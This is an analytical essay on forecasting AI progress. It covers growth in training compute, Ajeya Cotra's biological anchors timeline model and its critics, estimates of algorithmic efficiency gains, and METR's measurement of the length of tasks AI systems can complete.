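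Growth estimates based on record-setting runs are even more sensitive to outliers. For 2016 to 2022, the paper's table gives a doubling time of 8.5 months with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master and 7.5 months without them, though its text gives the first figure as a year. An unusually large run makes growth look faster if it falls near the end of the window and slower if it falls near the start. AlphaGo Zero therefore raised OpenAI's estimate of the growth rate and lowered Lyzhov's later one.

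### Growth since 2020 and what pays for it

Epoch AI now tracks only the leading language models, which excludes AlphaGo Zero. It estimates that their training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold, or doubling times of 6 to 4.6 months. That range includes the 4.8-month doubling time that Sevilla and colleagues found for language systems up to 2022. They found no consistent trend for game-playing systems.

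Most of this growth still comes from rising spending. If training compute grows fivefold a year and training costs grow 3.5-fold, spending accounts for nearly four-fifths of the doublings. The cost of a run depends on both the number of chips and how long they are used, so this figure combines K and L. If training budgets stopped growing, training compute would grow only as fast as price-performance, doubling every 1.7 years.

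The useful length of a training run is limited because a developer that waits can use better chips and methods, so a very long run may be overtaken by one that started later. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. Runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and at that rate would reach the limit around 2027. If they then stopped getting longer and everything else kept growing at the same rate, the doubling time of training compute would rise from 5.2 months to about 6.5.

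Spending on compute can grow further, but not indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If this spending, now close to $40 billion a year, continued to grow fourfold annually, it would reach $1 trillion a year in 2.3 years and exceed the world's present annual output in less than six.

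The leading companies have expanded faster than the supply of chips because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI expects that this may no longer be possible within a few years. The companies' growth would then depend on total chip production, which would be hard to speed up because the industry's capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months, so training compute that grew at the same rate would take nearly twice as long to double as it does now.

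### AlphaGo Zero projected to 2026

AlphaGo Zero appeared in October 2017, a little over 110 months before the end of 2026. The table starts from the 1.5 × 10^23 operations used to train it and compares each projection with xAI's Grok 4 of July 2025. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations.

| Doubling time | Basis | Operations at the end of 2026 | Multiple of Grok 4 |
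|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | OpenAI, 2012–2017 | 9 × 10^32 | 1.8 million |
| 5.2 months | Epoch AI, since 2020 | 4 × 10^29 | 700 |
| 6 months | Sevilla and colleagues, 2010–2022, rounded | 5 × 10^28 | 100 |
| 9.9 months | Sevilla and colleagues, large systems | 3 × 10^26 | 0.7 |
| 24 months | Moore's law | 4 × 10^24 | 0.007 |

No one could carry out the training run implied by OpenAI's rate. The largest data centre known to Epoch AI, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At a third of its rated speed, it would need almost 60,000 years to perform the run's 9 × 10^32 operations. At a rental price of $2 an hour per H100, the run would cost more than ten times the world's annual output.

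The six-month doubling time also gives too high a projection, though it was a reasonable estimate of how fast training compute was growing. A training run of the projected 5 × 10^28 operations would occupy Colossus 2 for more than three years and cost almost $90 billion. The error comes mainly from the starting point. The line that Sevilla and colleagues fitted to all systems after AlexNet passes through about 1.3 × 10^20 operations in October 2017. AlphaGo Zero used more than a thousand times as much compute, which put it almost five years ahead of the trend. Projecting from AlphaGo Zero assumes that developers would maintain this lead, which they did not.

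Unlike most AI systems, AlphaGo Zero learned from games against itself, so it could produce as much training data as its computing time allowed, and many chips could play at once. Its budget was also unusually large. Rough outside estimates cited by Sevilla and colleagues put its cost at $35 million, compared with $4.6 million for GPT-3.

If the forecaster starts from the fitted line instead and keeps its doubling time of 5.7 months, the projection for the end of 2026 is about 9 × 10^25. This is below Grok 4's training compute because the line describes a typical notable system, not the largest.

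The 9.9-month doubling time comes closest to predicting Grok 4's training compute, but only because two errors cancel out. AlphaGo Zero was too high a starting point even among large systems, and 9.9 months was too slow for the growth that followed. The line fitted to the large systems alone, extended to the end of 2026, gives only about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. No single rate fits the whole period, because training compute barely grew between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 and then doubled about every 5.8 months from GPT-3 to Grok 4.

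By 2026 available hardware no longer limited the largest training runs. Colossus 2 could repeat Grok 4's training in about 12 days, but developers were choosing to use their chips in other ways. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each major GPT model was roughly a hundred times larger than the last until OpenAI departed from that pattern with GPT-5 in 2025. Continuing the pattern would have taken about 10^27 operations for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

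### Kaplan's figures for Claude

Outsiders have had to estimate most of the recent figures because the leading companies stopped publishing them. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) adds that many of them used considerably fewer. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that some of the models below 10^26 set new performance records, which Kaplan attributed to rapid progress in algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports a clarification that the figure also covers reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards.

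In 2025, Anthropic corrected an outside estimate of the compute used to train one of its models. According to a note reproduced by Willison (2025), the company did not consider Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 10^26-operation model, and training it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

Vladimir Nesov's estimate for the early Claude Opus 4 models, raised in the discussion of Kaplan's post, shows how such estimates go wrong. Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of model sizes, had put the models at 3 × 10^26 operations. He inferred their size from Anthropic's prices, using assumptions about its profit margin and how efficiently its chips run, and then estimated the computing needed to train them. After Kaplan's disclosure, he suggested that Anthropic had used more precise arithmetic, which takes more chip time per operation, and less training data for the model's size. Each assumption had seemed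 reasonable, but together they made the estimate several times too high. By contrast, Sevilla and colleagues expected most of their estimates to be accurate within a factor of about two, because they could usually draw on published details.

Nesov also noted that "most" leaves room for exceptions. He thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than 10^26 operations.

Overestimating the training compute of recent models makes growth look too fast. Epoch AI reports a rise of about 10,000-fold among the five largest language models since 2020, which takes 5.7 years at fivefold a year. If the latest estimates are all three times too high, the true rise is about 3,300-fold, or 4.1-fold a year, and the doubling time is 5.9 months rather than 5.2. Any new forecast would also start from a level three times lower, so a threshold that seemed 1,000 times away, and 4.3 years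 off, would really be 3,000 times away and take about 5.6 years to reach. The actual correction should be smaller, because Anthropic's models are only part of the series.

Training compute has also become a poorer guide to which model is more capable. Kaplan compared models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, and by their scores on Anthropic's version of a combined capability index. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his figures for OpenAI's models. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but a lower index score (137 against 149), because o3's gains from reinforcement learning outweighed GPT-4.5's better pretraining. The scores come from different test setups, but Radar Digital reports a similar pattern among Anthropic's own models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly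 identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

The largest training runs generally used to produce the most capable models, but forecasters now have to choose which of the two to track. Training compute doubled about every 5.8 months from GPT-3 to Grok 4. From GPT-3 to a record-setting Claude model of mid-2026, which used fewer than 10^26 operations, the doubling time was nearly nine months or longer.

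## The 2020 biological anchors forecast

Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) estimated when a developer could first afford to train a "transformative model", one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute this would take and how quickly better algorithms would reduce that amount, then combined these estimates with trends in compute. Her median date was about 2050. By 2026 that looked much too late, largely because she had underestimated progress in algorithms.

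### Six estimates of the requirement

Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train such a model with 2020 methods. Nobody knows which biological process corresponds to training, so she used six comparisons, which she called biological anchors. A 2022 guide by Epoch AI gives the median requirement and weight for each. The last two columns show how fast Cotra expected better algorithms to reduce the requirement and the largest total reduction she allowed.

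| Anchor | Median operations | Weight | Halving time | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
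| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

The lifetime anchor starts from the computing a brain does from birth to age 32. Cotra adjusted this figure upwards, partly because engineers' designs are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. The evolution anchor adds up the computing done by all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any given time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm.

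The three neural network anchors together carry 65 percent of the weight. They assume a model that does about as much computing per second of experience as the brain does:

training compute = F × N × H

Here F is the number of operations per second of experience, N is the number of training examples, which rises with the size of the network, and H is the effective horizon length, or how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. That feedback comes within seconds for a model that answers true-or-false questions, but it might take years for one that learns to run a company. H ranges from one second to 17 minutes for the short horizon, from 17 minutes to 12 days for the medium, and from 12 days to 32 years for the long. Cotra considered H the largest source of uncertainty in her forecasting model.

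The genome anchor also uses the brain's computing speed, but gives the model only as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes. Cotra reserved the remaining 10 percent of the weight for the possibility that all six anchors are far too low. The combined distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, as *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* points out.

### From the requirement to 2050

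Cotra then estimated when developers could afford that much compute. Her forecast depends on three trends.

| Input | Assumption from 2025 | Yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for a given ability | Halves every 2 to 3.5 years | 1.2- to 1.4-fold |
| Price of compute | Halves every 2.5 years, levelling off after a millionfold fall | 1.3-fold |
| Spending on the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025, doubling every 2 years at first | 1.4-fold |

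Cotra capped spending on a single training run at 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP, a share she based on past projects such as the Manhattan Project.

For example, the medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10^34 operations. Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy about 4 × 10^17 operations in 2025, so $1 billion would buy 4 × 10^26, which is 26.2 doublings short. Each year, cheaper compute adds 0.4 of a doubling, higher spending 0.5 and better algorithms 0.5, for a total of 1.4. Closing the gap therefore takes 26.2 ÷ 1.4 = 18.7 years, until late 2043. Her spending cap would take effect only shortly before then.

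The full model gives a later median because it also includes the more demanding anchors. It gives a chance of affordable transformative AI of about 8 percent before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

The forecast's starting level for 2025 was only slightly below the training compute of Grok 4, because two errors had roughly cancelled out. In 2022 Cotra raised her estimate of how many operations a dollar would buy in 2025 nearly tenfold, to 3.8 × 10^18, and became more doubtful that anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run by then.

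### The growth rates in hindsight

Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He relied on a 2025 analysis by John Crox, which compared the growth rates assumed by Cotra and her colleague Tom Davidson with Epoch AI's data and projections. The comparison uses effective compute, which includes the gain from better algorithms. If developers use 3.6 times as much compute as a year earlier, and each operation achieves three times as much, effective compute grows almost 11-fold.

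Alexander reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Their estimates for spending and the price of compute were fairly close, although they didn't account for training runs getting longer. Their largest error was expecting algorithms to improve by about 30 percent a year, when the actual rate was closer to 200 percent, or threefold.

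The 3.6-fold figure for the forecast may be too high. Combined, Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 imply growth of 2.3- to 2.6-fold a year, and Crox put Davidson's original rate at about 2.5. Alexander's article also gives 3.6 as the measured growth of training compute before gains from algorithms, so he may have used the same number twice. With either the 3.6-fold figure or the lower ones, algorithms account for more than half of the shortfall.

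GPT-3 took roughly 10^23 operations to train, about 12 orders of magnitude below a requirement of 10^35. If effective compute grows g-fold a year, closing that gap takes 12 ÷ log10(g) years.

| Yearly growth of effective compute | Time to close the gap | Date, from 2020 | Delay if the requirement is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold | 29 years | 2049 | 2.4 years |
| 3.6-fold | 22 years | 2042 | 1.8 years |
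| 10.7-fold | 12 years | 2032 | 1.0 year |

An error in the growth rate lengthens or shortens the whole wait, while a tenfold error in the computing requirement changes it by only a year or two. Cotra nevertheless spent most of her effort on the requirement. That was understandable, since her estimates of it differed by a factor of ten trillion, but she examined the growth rates much less closely.

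### Davidson's successor model

Davidson's 2023 model, described in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, used a median requirement of 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms. Davidson replaced Cotra's steady exponential trends in hardware and algorithms with a growth model in which progress depends on research spending and speeds up as AI systems take over some of the research. According to Alexander, this moved the median date from 2053 to 2043, and Crox's rerun with Epoch AI's numbers moved it to 2030.

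The new growth rates explain only part of that second move. Crox found that they alone shifted the model's date from about 2040 to late 2034. He also lowered the threshold for full automation to about 2 × 10^32 operations, some 5,000 times below Davidson's. He judged that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, and he counted up from there. The model assumes that going from 1 percent to full automation takes about a millionfold increase in effective compute. With both changes, the date was late 2028. Crox's figure of 2030 is an average that includes faster and slower scenarios.

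The 2030 date therefore depends on a judgement about how much research AI could already automate, which is much harder to measure than the growth of training compute. Crox also had five years of data that Cotra lacked. His rerun shows what her method would have implied with better inputs, but those inputs may not have been available in 2020.

### One study of image classifiers

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's 2020 paper, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They measured how much compute it took to train newer image networks to match the accuracy of AlexNet, from 2012. By 2019, EfficientNet-b0 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass took half as much compute. Over the seven years,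 the compute required had halved about every 16 months.

A halving time of about 16 months corresponds to a gain of about 68 percent a year. Cotra lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years, which lowered the yearly gain to between 22 and 41 percent. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on a narrow task with a clear score, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

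Both the study and the adjustment made her estimate too low, but the study contributed more. On a logarithmic scale, the adjustment from 68 to 30 percent accounts for about a third of the distance between 30 percent and the later estimate of 200. The rest comes from measuring progress against AlexNet. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, and Alexander explains that measured progress can be ten times faster on a hard task than on an easy one, where researchers have already found most of the improvements.

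Hernandez and Brown had warned that it was unclear how far their results applied to other tasks. They measured faster gains in Go, the video game Dota 2 and machine translation. Their figure was also sensitive to small choices. If AlexNet's developers had stopped training after 62 passes instead of 90, they would have reached almost the same accuracy, but the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

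Alexander thinks correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones. In her model, that correction would also require lifting the limit on the total reduction in required compute. The next table repeats the medium-horizon calculation without the spending cap.

| Assumption about algorithms | Years after 2025 |
|---|---|
| Requirement halves every 2 years, as Cotra assumed | 18.7 |
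| Threefold gain a year, up to her 1,000-fold limit | 18.0 |
| Threefold gain a year without a limit | 10.5 |

If algorithms improve threefold a year, they reach a 1,000-fold gain in a little over six years. Cotra had meant 1,000-fold to be the limit on gains up to 2100. If she had corrected the rate and kept the limit, her date for this anchor would have moved by less than a year.

### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

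Later estimates are higher still. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with the problem that any one test soon becomes too easy to separate new models. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests by fitting

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, α sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-curve between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 percent. Because the fit uses neither dates nor training compute, the researchers could then ask how much less compute newer models needed to reach the same C.

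Their main estimate was about sixfold a year. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 Epoch AI essay by Anson Ho, reports that two other methods applied to the same data gave tenfold and 20-fold. Ho's own best guess, which includes training after the model has learned to predict text, is tenfold, with an 80 percent range of twofold to 50-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives twofold to sixfold, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates between threefold and fourfold.

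The last column below shows, for each rate, how much compute developers would need to match Grok 4's training run using 2020 algorithms.

| Source | Yearly gain | Halving time | Grok 4 in 2020-equivalent operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 1.2- to 1.4-fold | 24 to 42 months | 1 to 3 × 10^27 |
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7-fold | 16 months | 7 × 10^27 |
| Epoch AI's data, as used by Crox | 3-fold | 7.6 months | 1 × 10^29 |
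| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 4.6 months | 4 × 10^30 |
| Ho's best guess | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 5 × 10^31 |

Researchers therefore know the growth in effective compute only to within a factor of several hundred, even if they exclude the two oldest estimates.

Part of the disagreement comes from thin data, because few models with known compute have the same capability. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which matched Grok 4 about a month later with roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall more than 200 million-fold in a year. More elaborate statistical methods avoid such absurd results by making assumptions, such as that all companies have equally good algorithms on a given date. A critic of one of Ho's papers argued that this assumption alone could have made the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

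The estimates also measure different things. Some cover the most advanced models, while others track how little compute developers need to reproduce an existing ability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an estimate of the second kind. Catching up is easier because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one. Ho cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's ability with 3 percent of the training compute. Such reductions in compute don't help a company build the first model at a new level of ability. If they did, a 60-fold yearly gain would make Grok 4's training equivalent to about 4 × 10^35 operations, ten times the medium-horizon requirement.

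Better training data may explain much of what researchers have called algorithmic progress. Some of the rest may depend on scale. Ho describes experiments that compared a modern transformer with an older kind of language model. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating this trend to 10^23 operations gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold, although 10^23 is several orders of magnitude beyond the largest scale tested.

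If efficiency gains grow with scale, effective compute is no longer the product of two independent trends. A slowdown in training compute would then also slow measured algorithmic progress, and a forecast that multiplied the old rates together would be too early. Ho notes one reason to doubt that gains depend on scale: models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Better data would explain that improvement more easily than gains from scale.

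### Moore's law, thresholds and fixed rates

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's long report mostly elaborated one assumption, that Moore's law would continue. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, and that Cotra's model was useful because it calculated a date from this one. He added that the assumption turned out not to matter much, because AI seems likely to reach the threshold before Moore's law breaks down.

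Nostalgebraist's objection is largely correct as a description of the model. If the price of compute had stopped falling in 2025, Cotra's spending cap would allow a training run of about $2 trillion by 2100, which would buy 9 × 10^29 operations. The largest algorithmic gain she allowed would make that equivalent to 9 × 10^32, about a thirtieth of the medium-horizon requirement. Falling prices mattered so much because she had limited both spending and algorithmic progress, which in practice contributed more than she expected. Nostalgebraist had also remarked, almost in passing, that the forecast for algorithms rested on one paper about image classifiers, and Alexander concedes that this proved to be the weak point.

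Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the research institute MIRI, rejected the anchors themselves. He argued that the computing used by evolution or a human childhood is a poor guide to how much an AI project needs, and that researchers would find new methods that made the calculation irrelevant. Alexander had answered the second point in 2022, in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. He argued that a new method is a way of doing something with less computing, so the model already includes it as algorithmic progress. In 2026 he added that no shift large enough to invalidate the model had occurred. The nearest candidate was models that reason at length before answering, which arrived in 2024. Ho reports an estimate that early versions were worth about a tenfold gain in efficiency on some tests, or roughly two years of progress at threefold a year.

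That supports Alexander's reply for the period so far, but the reply has a drawback, because a forecaster who counts every new method as algorithmic progress can't assume that the rate of progress will be steady. Yudkowsky was also right about the direction of the error. He had argued that the date would fall before 2050 if either existing methods improved quickly or researchers found better ones.

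Alexander responds that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. Keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. This shows that the median is stable, but it could still be wrong. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo praised Cotra's framework but thought her compute requirements were much too high. When he lowered them and kept her other inputs, he got a median of about 2030. Faster growth and lower requirements can therefore both bring the date forward, and we can't tell from the date alone which correction is right.

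Only the lowest anchor, the lifetime anchor, has been tested much. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, training Grok 4 was equivalent to about 10^29 operations with 2020 algorithms. That is ten times the lifetime anchor's median, but Grok 4 did not transform the economy.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, criticised Cotra for treating the halving times for price and algorithms as single numbers, although she had given the compute requirement a wide distribution. He concluded that the model was overconfident, and he correctly expected algorithms to improve faster than she had assumed. Alexander agrees that distributions might have revealed how much the forecast depended on these rates. Cotra had let readers change the inputs, but her best guess gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those now considered typical.

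Distributions would have helped only if they were wide enough in the right direction. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, predicted several of the same inputs. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that their median answers would have moved Cotra's date from 2050 to about 2090. They expected spending on the largest run to reach $35 million by the end of 2024 and then double only every 8.4 years. Developers had already spent more than $35 million by 2023. A model built on these forecasters' uncertainty would have included more early dates than their median implied, but it would still have been further off than Cotra's.

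### Suspicions about the date

A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested a different explanation for the error, that social pressure may have largely determined the answer in advance. On this view, if Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she would have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. The reader was accusing her of the motivated reasoning that most people engage in, not of deceit.

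Alexander replied that looking into the details had made him less suspicious. Cotra had found only one suitable study of algorithmic progress in AI, so she had little freedom to choose another value, and most of her other inputs were about right. Even if she had rounded the study's figure up instead of down, the forecast would still have been much too late.

The reader answered that Cotra had plenty of freedom elsewhere in the forecast. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median to 2040. The reader counted about five reasons for the move, none of them a simple increase in the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra attributed the changes largely to further thought and conversation rather than new events. She also recalled that the model's original results had been close to her overall view at the time.

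Kokotajlo's result supports the reader's point that defensible inputs could give very different dates. It doesn't show that Cotra chose her inputs to reach 2050, and she had said openly which ones were weak. Her forecast of compute in 2025 also counts in her favour, because it was bold at the time and events could have proved it wrong within five years. Her thresholds couldn't be checked in this way, so the agreement between the model's date and her own expectations was weak evidence for either.

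## The length of tasks AI systems can complete

METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI system can complete. Forecasters can extend it without an estimate like Cotra's of how much computing an ability requires, but they must assume that success on METR's test tasks carries over to the work people are paid to do.

### How METR computes a horizon

The measure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025). Kwa and colleagues paid skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed each attempt. The length of a task is the geometric mean (an average on a logarithmic scale) of the times for successful attempts. Each AI system makes several attempts at every task, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

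For each system, METR fits a logistic curve to these results. It can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80 percent horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). A system with a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6 would succeed on 66 percent of four-hour tasks, but its 80 percent horizon would be only about 70 minutes.

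The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, plotted against the systems' release dates. The slope gives the doubling time.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and AI systems usually finish them much faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and a system may do much better on some than on others. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon of a little over two hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

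### Seven months or four

Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and said that growth might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026 METR revised its estimates with a larger set of 228 tasks, and found doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days for systems released since 2024.

The result depended on the set of tasks as well as the window. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizon of an early GPT-4 by 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different things.

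On 20 November, METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, have a horizon of about one working week, and that this horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

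A horizon of one working month, which METR counts as 167 hours, is 2.1 doublings from a horizon of one 40-hour working week. A working year of 2,000 hours is 5.6 doublings from the same starting point. The table counts from the date of the November update.

| Basis of the doubling time | Doubling time | One working month | One working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems from 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | December 2027 | December 2029 |
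| Systems since 2023, January revision | 131 days | August 2027 | November 2028 |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | July 2027 | July 2028 |
| Systems since 2024, January revision | 89 days | May 2027 | April 2028 |

The choice of rate moves the first date by seven months and the second by 20 months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra some weeks before the update, so counting from its release would make all the dates slightly earlier. In 2025 METR expected a one-month horizon in about 2030. Even the slowest rate now gives a date about two years earlier, because horizons have since grown faster than that rate.

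The year after the January estimates offers a rough test of the three windows. METR had put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. A year's growth from there gives 19 hours at the slowest rate, 37 at the middle rate and 92 at the fastest. The reported horizon of a working week is closest to the middle projection. Including old data made the forecast too low, while using the shortest window made it too high. This is only one comparison, and METR changed its tasks in between.

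### Errors in the horizon and errors in the trend

Estimates of individual models' time horizons are very uncertain, and David Rein of METR has called the measurement "extremely noisy." METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). That interval spans 3.7 doublings, which would take 16 months at the middle rate.

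The interval was so wide because the model could do nearly every task in the test. To locate a horizon, METR needs tasks that a system fails as well as tasks that it completes. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) said that the best systems solved almost all of even the enlarged set. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

Saturation also makes the result depend more on the statistical model. In an example from METR, a researcher changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The change made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50 percent at a shorter task length. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon to a little over seven hours. Correcting a mistake in the fitting method lowered the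 horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and affected those of older models less.

The human times are another weak point. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. About 80 percent of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are probably too high, because overestimated tasks are more likely to end up at the top of the list. METR's rough correction for this noise lowers the leading models' horizons by about 30 percent, but METR could not rule out a reduction of 60 percent or none at all. According to Faisal, most human times in the November set are also estimates.

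These errors matter less for the trend if they affect all systems alike. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for failed human attempts and uncertain times. Horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A shift that large in the horizon changes the forecast date by about five months at the middle rate, whether the target horizon is a month or a century.

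An error that grows with task length is more serious because it changes the slope. Tom Cunningham of METR points out that if the estimates for long tasks are consistently too high or too low, METR may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler could not test a related possibility, that stronger professionals had attempted the harder tasks.

The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon near the bottom of this range in 2023, which could have made growth over the next two years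 look faster than the underlying progress. This effect can't explain the growth since Opus 4.5, whose horizon was already above five hours.

### Four curves through the same results

The projections so far have assumed a constant doubling time. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tests that assumption with a Bayesian reanalysis of the January 2026 data. It borrows a method from educational testing that assigns an ability to each student and a difficulty to each exam question, with AI systems as the students and METR's tasks as the questions. The reanalysis allows two tasks that take people equally long to differ in difficulty, whereas METR's own model treats them as equally hard.

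The reanalysis then fits four curves to ability over time. The first is a straight line, which means exponential growth in the horizon because ability is on a logarithmic scale. The second is a quadratic curve, which makes the doubling time shrink. The third is a power law, which can curve up or down but curved towards faster growth when fitted to the data. The fourth levels off. All four fit the existing results about equally well.

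| Curve for ability | Mean date of a one-month horizon | 95% interval | Mean date of a 125-year horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 – May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 – October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 – January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 – January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 – October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 – March 2032 |
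| Levelling off | Almost never | – | Almost never | – |

The straight line has a doubling time of 4.3 months, the same as METR's 131 days, but it reaches a one-month horizon more than a year after the date calculated above. Much of the difference seems to come from the definition of a month. At that doubling time, Opus 4.5's horizon would reach 167 hours, METR's month, by about September 2027 and 720 hours, a month of 24-hour days, by about June 2028. The reanalysis therefore appears to count calendar months, which makes its threshold more than four times METR's and delays the date by about nine months.

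The intervals are probably too narrow. The reanalysis treats the human times as exact, and it assumes that progress stays near a smooth curve instead of following a random walk, in which errors accumulate.

A METR researcher replied that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that some of the curves would fit those early years badly. The researcher guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best, which would rule out both the plateau and the sharpest acceleration. The reanalysis then added the older systems, found that the curves still fitted about equally well, and argued that the later data were probably the better basis. Growth changed pace at about the point where those data begin, and no single smooth curve follows the change well.

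Older data can help rule out curves, but only if the same process produced the old and new results. In about 2024, companies began training models heavily with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, which is a specific reason to doubt that the process stayed the same.

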